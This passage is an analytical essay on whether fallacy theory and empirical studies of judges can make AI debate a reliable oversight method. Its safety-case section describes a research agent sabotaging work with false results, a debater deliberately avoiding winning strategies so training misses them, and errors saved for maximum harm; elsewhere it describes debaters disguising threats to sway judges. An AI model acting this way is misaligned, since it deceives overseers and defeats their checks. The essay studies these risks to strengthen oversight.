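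The probabilities in the Bayesian account are degrees of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so two people with different initial beliefs can rate the same argument differently. A judge who starts with a foolish opinion can update it correctly and still end up with a foolish one. And a judge who doesn't know the subject will rarely know how probable the evidence would be if the conclusion were false. The Bayesian account describes what makes an argument strong better than the ten rules do, but it is harder to apply from a transcript.

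### What the dialogical accounts can say in reply

Defenders of the rules can point out that the rules already contain standards for inference. A pattern of reasoning must have what pragma-dialecticians call problem validity, meaning that it helps to resolve disputes. Two gamblers who agree that a losing streak makes a win more likely have not met this standard. Without problem validity, according to Garssen and van Laar, the parties reach at most a pseudo-resolution. However, Garssen and van Laar assess a pattern of reasoning by how well it promotes criticism, not by how often it leads to the truth.

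Siegel and Biro object that criticisms differ in quality. Suppose someone claims that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. One critic replies that it has the lowest population density of any European city, and another that it has many beautiful canals. The first reply, if true, is a serious objection, while the second is irrelevant. Explaining the difference requires saying that low density is a good reason not to believe the claim, which is an epistemic standard. This seems right, and it matters in AI debate because a judge who rewarded criticism without weighing it would reward debaters for irrelevant points.

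Pragma-dialecticians also say that their rules resolve disagreements "on the merits". Botting (2012), in *Pragma-Dialectics Epistemologized*, discusses the related claim that argumentation exists to resolve disputes "on the basis of the better argument", which seems to build quality into the goal. But the founders of pragma-dialectics followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that tests can refute a theory but never support it. Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, asks what follows when a position survives criticism. Either survival gives no reason to believe the position, and the other party can keep doubting it, or it does give a reason, and pragma-dialectics depends on justification after all. A judge in an AI debate can't avoid this question, because the verdict has to rest on which arguments survived.

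The best reply in defense of the rules is that some faults, such as Dan's straw man about ice taking up room, can occur only between parties. A Bayesian can explain why refuting a view Ruth doesn't hold should leave the judge's confidence in her answer unchanged, but the judge can apply that explanation only by checking what Ruth said. And if Dan stops Ruth from speaking, he has done something wrong without giving an argument to evaluate.

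Siegel and Biro themselves suggest that the two theories may be complementary, one about how to conduct a discussion and the other about how to evaluate an argument. That division suits AI debate, where rules of conduct can help relevant reasons reach the judge undistorted, but the judge still has to work out how strong those reasons are.

### When nobody has found a flaw

Suppose Dan gives a long argument, Ruth looks for a flaw and doesn't find one, and the judge accepts Dan's answer for that reason. The judge is arguing from ignorance, concluding that the argument must be correct because nobody has shown it to be faulty. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely Ruth was to find a flaw if there was one.

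Assume that the argument had an even chance of being correct before Ruth looked, and that she never finds a flaw in a correct argument. Let *m* be the probability that she misses the flaw in a faulty one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the argument is correct, given that she found nothing, is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*m*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *m*)

| Share of faulty arguments in which Ruth misses the flaw | Probability that an argument is correct if she finds nothing |
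|---|---|
| 99% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

Suppose there are 200 arguments and half are correct. If Ruth misses 90% of flaws, 190 arguments survive, and about 53% of those are correct. If she misses 10%, 110 survive, and about 91% are correct. The transcripts could look identical in both cases, with Dan having answered every question and Ruth having run out of objections. But when Ruth misses 90% of flaws, the judge learns almost nothing from her running out of objections, because 50% of the arguments were correct to begin with.

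The judge also needs to know how often Ruth can make a correct argument look faulty. Suppose she misses 90% of real flaws and persuades the judge of an imaginary flaw in 20% of correct arguments. Then 80 of the 100 correct arguments survive, along with 90 of the 100 faulty ones. Only 47% of the surviving arguments are correct, so survival is slight evidence that an argument is faulty.

The starting probability also matters. If only one argument in ten is correct, an argument that survives an opponent who misses just 10% of flaws and never raises a false alarm is still only 53% likely to be correct. In an AI debate, both debaters have a case to defend. Suppose one argument is correct and the other is faulty, but neither debater finds a flaw in the other's. If they are equally good at finding flaws, their silence favors neither argument, and the judge still has a 50% chance of picking the correct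 one.

More scrutiny helps if it is independent. If an argument starts with an even chance of being correct and survives 20 opponents who each independently miss 90% of flaws, the chance that it is correct rises to about 89%. Twenty copies of one model would probably miss many of the same flaws, so surviving them would raise the chance by less.

These numbers make the third premise more precise. A rule makes an argument's survival more informative if it helps opponents find real flaws without creating too many false ones. For instance, if a rule against evasion cut the share of missed flaws from 90% to 50%, the figure would rise from 0.53 to 0.67. A strict word limit could have the opposite effect if it left no room to explain a flaw.

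The judge can check that both sides followed the rules and still not know what share of flaws the debaters missed. A designer could estimate that share by planting errors in arguments and counting how many the opponents catch. The estimate would apply to errors like the planted ones, and the designer can plant only errors that somebody already knows how to make.

### Truth as the result of best play

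In AI debate, Irving and colleagues expect the game as a whole to lead to the truth when both debaters choose the best moves available, so the theory doesn't require every move to be legitimate.

A small game shows how this is supposed to work. The cube is back in fresh water, and Ruth is defending the correct answer, that the water level stays the same. She can open with her argument about weight or with a measurement. Dan then replies once, and the judge decides. Each row of the table is one path through the tree of possible debates.

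| Ruth's opening | Dan's reply | Judge sides with |
|---|---|---|
| The cube melts into the weight of water it displaced | Ice takes up room | Ruth |
| The cube melts into the weight of water it displaced | Part of the cube is above the surface, and that water must go somewhere | Ruth |
| A ruler showed no change in the level | The ruler was too coarse to show a small rise | Dan |
| A ruler showed no change in the level | Ice takes up room | Ruth |

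We can find the best moves by working backwards from the verdicts. If Ruth opens with the measurement, Dan will criticise the ruler and win, but if she opens with the argument about weight, he loses whatever he says. So she opens with weight, and the correct answer wins. The judge sees only one row, but that row is informative because strong players chose it after considering the others.

The rules don't need to ban Dan's straw man in this game, because it never works. His objection to the ruler is legitimate, yet it defeats a correct answer, though only if Ruth opens badly. The rules should therefore be assessed by whether the judge decides correctly when both debaters play well.

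Suppose the judge wrongly accepts the reply in the second row. Dan can then beat either opening, so best play leads to the wrong answer. With one more turn, Ruth could explain that the part below the surface shrinks. If the judge follows the explanation, Ruth wins again.

**What the theorem establishes.** Irving and colleagues made this idea precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The two-move game about a question *q* then corresponds to the formula

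∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is an opening *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge sides with the first player. Longer debates add alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who could only check a single proposed answer would be limited to the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

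The proof uses a standard theorem that any problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula, with a polynomial-time test at the end. One debater chooses the "there is" values, the other chooses the "for every" values, and the judge runs the test. The first debater has a winning strategy exactly when the answer to the problem is yes.

Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Dan claims there are seven primes between 0 and 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). He has to divide his total between the two halves of the range, and Ruth picks the half he has miscounted. They repeat this until one number is left.

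| Range in dispute | Dan's count for each half | What Ruth disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 for 14 and 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that Dan's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, and Ruth wins. A debate over sixteen numbers takes four rounds, and one over about a trillion takes forty. Dan had to put his extra prime somewhere among the numbers, though he could choose where.

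Ruth can win this game only if she knows which half Dan has miscounted. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so she always knows. For a very large range, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for an exact count would take far too long, and a real debater might have to guess. Training would also have to find the best strategies, which the theorem does not address.

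The theorem makes an even bigger assumption about the judge. For each problem, it lets us choose a program that gives the right verdict at the end of the debate, but nobody can choose a human judge to fit the question in this way. Irving and colleagues describe the results as "analogies only" and discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They argue that if the judge's ability is above some threshold, the debaters' abilities would be the main limit on debate, but they leave open whether people are above it.

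A human judge would also have to accept the unfamiliar convention that refuting one point is enough to win. Without it, the debaters would have to go through every branch of the tree. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose credit for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. If Dan makes an emotionally powerful point and a feeble one, and Ruth exposes the feeble one as misleading, the judge may still believe the powerful one. The convention also works badly for a case built from several pieces of weak evidence. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if they overstate it.

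Finally, the judge must be able to check the disputed facts. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

### Soundness relative to what the players said

Computer scientists have proved other theorems about dialogues between software agents, and some resemble the guarantee a judge would want. A soundness theorem states that any claim a procedure accepts meets some standard, so its usefulness to a judge depends on what that standard is.

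*A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) studies dialogues in which two agents build a shared knowledge base by contributing rules of inference, assumptions and "contraries", which are statements that would defeat an assumption. On the least strict of three standards, a claim is acceptable if it rests on a set of assumptions that does not attack itself and can counterattack every set that attacks it. Fan and Toni prove that if a dialogue follows certain rules and passes a test at the end, its opening claim is acceptable in the shared knowledge base.

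That knowledge base contains only what the agents have said, and Fan and Toni allow an agent to state "made-up" rules. Suppose Dan adds the rule that the level rises if ice takes up room, and then states as a fact that ice takes up room. In this system, an attack can target only an assumption, and Dan has made none. Ruth therefore cannot attack his argument, and his false conclusion is acceptable. The theorem is still correct, because his conclusion follows from what he said.

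Prakken's result about his dialogue game has the same limit, because it ties winning to the premises stated so far. Garssen and van Laar's starting points play a similar role in pragma-dialectics. The PSPACE result is instead relative to the judge's verdicts, which is an advantage if the judge can check a claim directly, such as whether 15 is prime or whether a quotation appears in a book. The agents in Fan and Toni's dialogues could reach the truth if they started from true and sufficiently complete information and reported it honestly, but a supervisor who knew they would do this would have little need for the debate.

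### What a developer would have to add

To rely on debate, a developer would need to connect the theorems to a real system. UK AISI set out what that would take in its 2025 sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI did not think a developer could yet make a strong case on this basis.

The sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. UK AISI defines honesty here as giving correct answers. The case rests on four claims.

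| Claim | What could make it false | How the developer might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to best play | A debater avoids a winning strategy so that training will not reinforce it | Evidence that no large rewards remain unexplored, which nobody yet knows how to obtain reliably |
| Near best play, answers are wrong in only a small share of cases | Judges make systematic errors, or small errors change the result | A proof about the protocol and trials with human judges |
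| The error rate stays low once the system is in use | The system meets new situations or behaves differently outside training | Continued training during use |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | The system saves its errors for the cases where they do most damage | Isolation, regular resets and extra checks on each paper |

The failure UK AISI describes for the first claim would also mislead the judge in the earlier example. If Ruth could find flaws but has learned not to look for them, Dan's arguments will survive whether or not they are correct. One of UK AISI's ideas for detecting hidden strategies is to keep one debater fixed and train the other further against it. If Dan's reward hardly falls when Ruth gets this extra training, that is some evidence that she was not missing flaws she could have learned to find. It is not conclusive, because she could still miss the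 same flaws after the extra training.

The second claim is the most closely related to truth. UK AISI divides it into two parts using an imagined process, *M*, that would take far too much computation to run. *M* would construct every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges to decide at the end of every path. The developer must show that the debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and that *M*'s answers are mostly true. Mathematics can help with the first part. The second depends on the judgement of the people *M* simulates and on how faithfully it simulates them. UK AISI expects random mistakes to average out over training, but not shared biases. A developer could compare verdicts with known answers in mathematics, although people who judge well there might judge badly elsewhere.

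Rules of dialogue could help here. UK AISI points out that *M* might miss an equivocation, since each judge sees only the end of a path. Cross-examination is meant to deal with this problem, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol used in the sketch, does not include it. UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block types of claim about which people are often systematically wrong. Such a rule would have to be justified by evidence of how judges go wrong, whether or not the blocked claim would count as a fallacy between two people trying to settle a disagreement.

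Even then, the result would only limit the share of wrong answers, without guaranteeing that any particular answer is right. If the agent took 10,000 actions between resets and 1% were wrong, it would take 100 wrong actions. UK AISI assumes that the agent chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible.

As an extra precaution, the developer would debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate and a sound paper has a 95% chance. If the debates were independent, a false paper would pass five in a row about 3 times in 10,000, and a sound one about 77% of the time. But if a false paper passes because it exploits a belief that all the judges share, it could be as likely to pass all five debates as to pass one.

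## Whether judges and models recognise violations

The second premise of the case for using fallacy theory is that someone in the protocol can recognise violations and act on them. A high rate of correct verdicts doesn't show this. A judge may pick the right answer without noticing that the other side argued badly, or may notice a fallacy and still find the rest of the speech convincing.

### What ordinary people find unreasonable

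Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels tested whether people with no training in argumentation agree with the rules of pragma-dialectics. They thought the rules were too abstract to ask about directly, so they had participants read short dialogues and rate how reasonable one speaker's contribution was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Some contributions broke a rule, while others looked similar but broke none.

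*The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports the first of these experiments, in which 92 secondary-school pupils rated 48 dialogues. In 36 of them, the second speaker replied with a fallacious personal attack, known as an *ad hominem*. In the other 12, the reply was a sound argument. The attacks took three forms:

- **Direct:** One speaker says that a Ford drives better, and the other answers that they "don't know the first thing about cars".
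- **Indirect:** A politician recommends a building contractor, and an opponent points out that the politician's father-in-law owns the company.
- **Tu quoque ("you too"):** Someone who has just heard that chocolate is bad for their weight replies that the other speaker's tummy is growing too.

The fallacious replies scored 3.75 on average and the sound ones 5.29. Pupils were strictest about attacks in scientific discussions, which the instructions described as a way to resolve a difference of opinion and come closer to the truth. They rated the indirect and tu quoque attacks as unreasonable only in that setting. Telling judges what an exchange is for may therefore make them less tolerant of fallacies, although the content of the dialogues also differed between settings.

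Later experiments brought the total to 24 types of fallacy, and the researchers repeated some of the experiments with participants from the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Fallacy | Fallacious version | Sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Open threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Veiled threat | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Direct personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
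| Indirect personal attack | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| Tu quoque | 4.45 | 5.29 |
| Declaring a position beyond question | 2.68 | 5.67 |
| Appeal to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| False analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Rejecting a claim because it would be unwelcome if true | 3.92 | 4.39 |

Only tu quoque scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale. People seem to share many of the norms behind the rules, and further tests found that they were not merely objecting to rudeness. But people who agree with a norm may not notice when someone breaks it, and Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, states that the research "was not about recognizing fallacies". The researchers deliberately wrote clear cases, put them in short dialogues and told participants which contribution to rate. A judge in an AI debate first has to find the bad move in a long exchange.

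The pupils in the first experiment also had help that a judge would lack. Their instructions told them to assume that both speakers were telling the truth, because people in a trial run had found it confusing not to know whether they were. In the quarrel over the physics handbook, whether Dan's attack on Ruth's record is fair depends partly on whether she misquoted the book.

The experiments covered violations of only four of the ten rules, those on freedom, the obligation to defend, argument schemes and concluding. They left out the rules against straw men, false starting points and confusing language. Spotting a straw man requires comparing an attack with what the other party said earlier, which is harder to test in a dialogue of two short turns. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about some of the faults that matter most in AI debate.

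### Fallacies in disguise

People often miss fallacies even though they disapprove of them. Van Eemeren and Garssen argue that this is because arguers know fallacies are unreasonable and disguise them as legitimate moves. The disguise works more easily because listeners tend to assume that anyone who offers reasons is being reasonable. The ratings for threats fit this explanation, since a veiled threat scored almost two points higher than an open one.

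People can judge a fallacy less harshly when it resembles a reasonable argument. A personal attack, for example, can look like a fair question about someone's expertise. In two experiments, people found direct personal attacks substantially less unreasonable when the person attacked had posed as an authority. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (2014) examines threats that resemble well-meant advice, in which the speaker seems to have no responsibility for the unpleasant consequences. People were more inclined to accept these than plain threats.

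The third disguise relies on ambiguity. "This drug can't be dangerous, because a ban would ruin the company" is a bad argument, since a ban's effect on the company has no bearing on whether the drug is dangerous. "This drug should not be regarded as dangerous, because a ban would ruin the company" is harder to fault, because it could be either a claim about the drug or a recommendation about how to treat it, and consequences are relevant to a recommendation. As the researchers expected, people judged the ambiguous form less harshly.

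A debater could use any of these disguises. Dan might warn Ruth, apparently for her own good, that debaters who keep asking about the weight of ice tend to lose the judge's sympathy. If she stops asking, he has silenced a legitimate challenge without saying anything that sounds like a threat. If judges penalised only open threats, training would reward disguised ones over them. The experiments show that disguise makes fallacies more acceptable to people, but they don't measure how often a judge looking for fallacies would recognise the disguised ones.

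### Why a label does not settle a violation

The same kind of move can be sound or fallacious, so van Eemeren and Garssen use "personal attack" for the general move and "ad hominem" only for its fallacious use. A judge or program that identifies a personal attack must still decide whether it breaks a rule.

Garssen describes two situations in which a personal attack breaks no rule. One is when a person's character is the subject of the dispute. If someone says "You can trust me with the car; my driving is fine", a reasonable reply is that they have borrowed it twice and damaged it both times. The first experiment used this exchange as one of its sound arguments. The other situation is when a speaker has offered their own expertise as a reason to believe them. "You don't know the first thing about cars" is a fair challenge to someone who has said "Take my word for it, I know about cars". The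 same sentence is a fallacy in reply to an argument about how a Ford drives.

Even experts can disagree about a real case. In 2007, a Dutch journalist said on television that a well-known lawyer had acted immorally by representing both a businessman and that businessman's enemy. The lawyer replied on another programme that the journalist was a "quizmaster" who knew nothing about such matters. Garssen finds no violation in the journalist's attack, because the journalist's claim was about the lawyer's conduct, but he considers the lawyer's reply fallacious, because the journalist had never claimed to be an expert. Somebody could object that knowledge of the legal profession is relevant to whether a lawyer may represent both clients. To settle the point, a judge would have to decide what the journalist's argument relied on, which can't be determined from the label "ad hominem".

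Whether a move is a violation can also depend on the setting. Van Eemeren and Garssen note that questioning a witness's reliability is appropriate in a criminal trial but out of place in an academic debate. An AI debate is closer to the trial whenever a debater reports something the judge can't check. Van Eemeren and Garssen also give misquoting an authority as an example of a move that is fallacious in every setting. A quotation-checking tool can catch such misquotations.

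### Correct verdicts from human and AI judges

Most experiments on AI debate measure whether judges choose the right answer. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, for example, debate made people more accurate. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten unfamiliar topics, such as hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate with three short turns per side, and then chose and rated again.

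Confidence after the debate was a partial guide to accuracy. In a pooled sample of people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. When several people's verdicts were combined in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

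Weaker AI models did not benefit as consistently. When models were given no particular belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly the result expected from guessing.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a true or a false belief. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started from a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started from a false one. The debates appear to have moved both groups slightly towards what they already believed, which would be unexpected if the judges were responding to flaws in the arguments. However, the researchers told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the reasons were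 strong enough, so the result may partly reflect how it balanced those two instructions.

Discussion among several AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that did not have to agree, judges in the minority switched sides 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% against 17.7%). More varied panels of seven improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels combined different models with different personas, so it is unclear which made the difference.

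Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the judges could question them. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time.

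Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. In those cases, only 39.5% of judges with mainstream views kept the correct answer. An opposing debater seems to protect against this, since judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all debates, compared with 22.9% of all sessions with an adviser.

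Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a session with one adviser. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such personas.

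Both studies measured judges' verdicts and confidence, but not whether judges recognised faulty moves. A judge who kept the right answer after a debate may have noticed a fallacy in the other side's argument, found the better argument more convincing, or been unwilling to change their mind. Rahman and colleagues' participants also wrote a justification for each final verdict. Researchers could study recognition by checking whether justifications like these mention faults that were actually in the debate.

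In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, manipulation shifted verdicts overall, but fallacies alone had no significant effect. Readers were also asked about recognition, and only 11% identified the type of manipulation.

### Judges who check and judges who take someone's word

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to observing how a judge responds to an objection. One AI model proposes and defends an answer, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. This is not quite AI debate in the usual sense, because the critic does not have to oppose the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with solutions a computer could check.

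Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, adding a critic made no significant difference.

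To find out why, they reviewed the judges' written responses and recorded whether each judge had checked the answer for itself. The table covers cases where the judge's verdict was correct.

| Judge | Checked the answer, no critic | Checked the answer, with critic | Change in score with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
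| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

The three judges that benefited almost always worked through the problem themselves. The other two did so less often after a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as evidence without testing it. Their critics were also no better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones, so these judges had little to gain from the critiques. Because there were only five judge-critic pairs, and the same two had both problems, the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's habits from that of the critic's ability.

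Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts and checking, but only checks on whether an answer was correct, not on whether anyone had argued unfairly. Whether a judge checks a claim or takes someone's word for it still matters for fallacy charges. If Ruth complains that Dan has misrepresented her, a judge that accepts the complaint without checking the record has not recognised a violation, and would be just as likely to accept a false complaint.

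The critic's opening statement accounted for essentially all of the improvement, and removing the models' later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. The rebuttals may not have helped because the tasks gave judges something definite to check, such as an input that made a program fail. But a judge might need to see a reply before assessing a charge of equivocation.

### Questioning a model about its own argument

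Could a model assess the quality of an argument when no correct answer is available? Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tried this with moral dilemmas. They used the critical questions attached to Walton's argumentation schemes to test whether a model could defend its own decision. The test covered nine models and 200 dilemmas, and had four phases:

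1. **Response.** The model decides what to do and justifies the decision. The researchers also record the reasoning it produced before deciding.
2. **Questions.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. It does this separately for the reasoning and the justification.
3. **Defence.** The model answers the questions.
4. **Scoring.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently assess the answers.

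For example, suppose the dilemma is whether a teacher should tell a pupil's parents something the pupil said in confidence. A model's answer is that she should, because the pupil's safety comes first. This is value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it serves a value. The questions might be whether telling the parents conflicts with another value, such as trust, and whether some other action would protect the pupil just as well.

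The judges apply three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. The claims should be reasonable to believe, they should bear on the conclusion, and together they should give enough reason to accept it. Judges score each answer and then the defence as a whole. A defence fails if it gets the lowest score on any of these points. This produced 6,778 assessments, each by one judge of one defence.

The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases. Because only 18.2% of defences counted as failures, two judges who each failed that share at random would still agree about 70% of the time (0.818² + 0.182² ≈ 0.70). The real judges did considerably better, but they disagreed about 352 defences, when only around 617 counted as failures. A human reviewer settled the disagreements, but nothing in the procedure would have revealed cases where both judges made the same mistake.

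| Model | Defences that failed | Stability of position (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.53 |

Models rarely gave irrelevant answers or made unreasonable claims. They failed mainly because their answers did not sufficiently support the conclusion or fully address the questions. Llama's result is partly due to formatting errors that disrupted the scoring. Claude's result is harder to dismiss, since GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences about as harshly as Claude did. But Claude's average quality score was 0.79, the same as DeepSeek's, so ranking the models by failures alone is misleading.

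Weak defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", and more expressions of doubt such as "I believe", than strong ones, but were not noticeably shorter. Under questioning, models usually narrowed their claims instead of contradicting themselves. The judges found that the model had flatly contradicted or abandoned its original argument in only 144 cells, about 2%, and in all of those the defence as a whole also failed to answer the questions.

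A change of position is hard to score. Suppose the model, when asked about trust, concedes that the teacher should tell the parents only if the pupil is in danger. This could be a sensible response to a good question or a way to avoid defending the original claim. Henselmans and colleagues draw on Walton and Krabbe's view that a dialogue is pointless if one party either never gives way or avoids commitment whenever a question becomes difficult. Their scoring can detect that a claim has become narrower, but not whether the change was justified.

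They therefore left stability of position out of the failure rate. But narrowing a claim could still lower a model's other scores, because a heavily qualified answer gives less support to the original decision. They also searched for phrases that signal a concession, such as "you're right", but only 3.3% of the defences contained one, too few to settle the matter. Since the dilemmas had no agreed answers, nobody could check whether a concession had moved the model closer to the truth.

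Researchers could make that check in an experiment on AI debate with known answers. Dan, for example, would be right to give up the claim that the water level rises. But researchers often forbid debaters to concede their assigned answers, which prevents the behaviour they would need to observe.

The test also has only one respondent, a model with no opponent whose position it could distort or whose questions it could use up. The questions come from a list that depends on the scheme, nobody follows up on an evasive answer, and nobody gains from exposing a mistake. The results are evidence that models can answer standard objections to their own arguments and that two models often agree on how good the answers are, but not that a debater or a judge can catch an opponent's straw man.

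In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model that could be compared used a different scheme in its justification than in its reasoning. The reasoning was also slightly easier to defend, perhaps because models could see both texts while defending it. In an AI debate, an opponent who asks critical questions about a public argument may therefore not be testing the considerations that led to the answer. This matters more if the aim is to learn whether the model can be trusted than if the judge only needs to know whether the public argument is good.

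### What an automatic fallacy detector would need

A designer might want a model to flag fallacies as they occur so that the judge does not have to find them. The model could miss real violations or wrongly flag sound moves. Testing it only on known fallacies would show how often it misses violations, but not how often it flags sound moves.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of sound moves, and that one move in 20 is a violation. In 1,000 moves, it would flag 40 of the 50 violations and 95 of the 950 sound moves, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right. A debater who made ten sound moves would have a 65% chance of receiving at least one false warning, if the errors were independent. The detector would have to flag fewer than one sound move in 200 for nine in ten of its warnings to be right.

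Even the less accurate detector could be useful in training. If each flag carried a penalty of 0.3, a debater would lose 0.24 on average for a violation and 0.03 for a sound move, and so would still have a reason to avoid violations. But false alarms would probably fall mostly on sound moves that resemble fallacies, such as a fair question about an opponent's reliability. Debaters would learn to avoid those too, and the judge would lose information. They would also learn to disguise real violations, and a detector that flagged only obvious cases would encourage this.

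In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than inventing objections to correct ones, especially on the logic puzzles. This suggests that a model looking for violations might miss real ones more often than it raises false alarms. It is only partial evidence, because these critics were checking solutions and, unlike debaters, had no reward for winning.

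The experiments on human judgement paired each fallacy with a sound move that looked like it, so people could not do well by objecting to every personal attack. A better test of a detector could do the same for AI debate, and put the relevant context several turns earlier. In one transcript, Ruth would offer her experience with a measuring instrument as a reason to believe her, and Dan would reply that she had never used one. In another, she would rely only on the argument about weight, and Dan would give the same reply. Only the second reply would be a fallacy, so a detector that flagged both, or neither, would not be recognising when a rule was broken.
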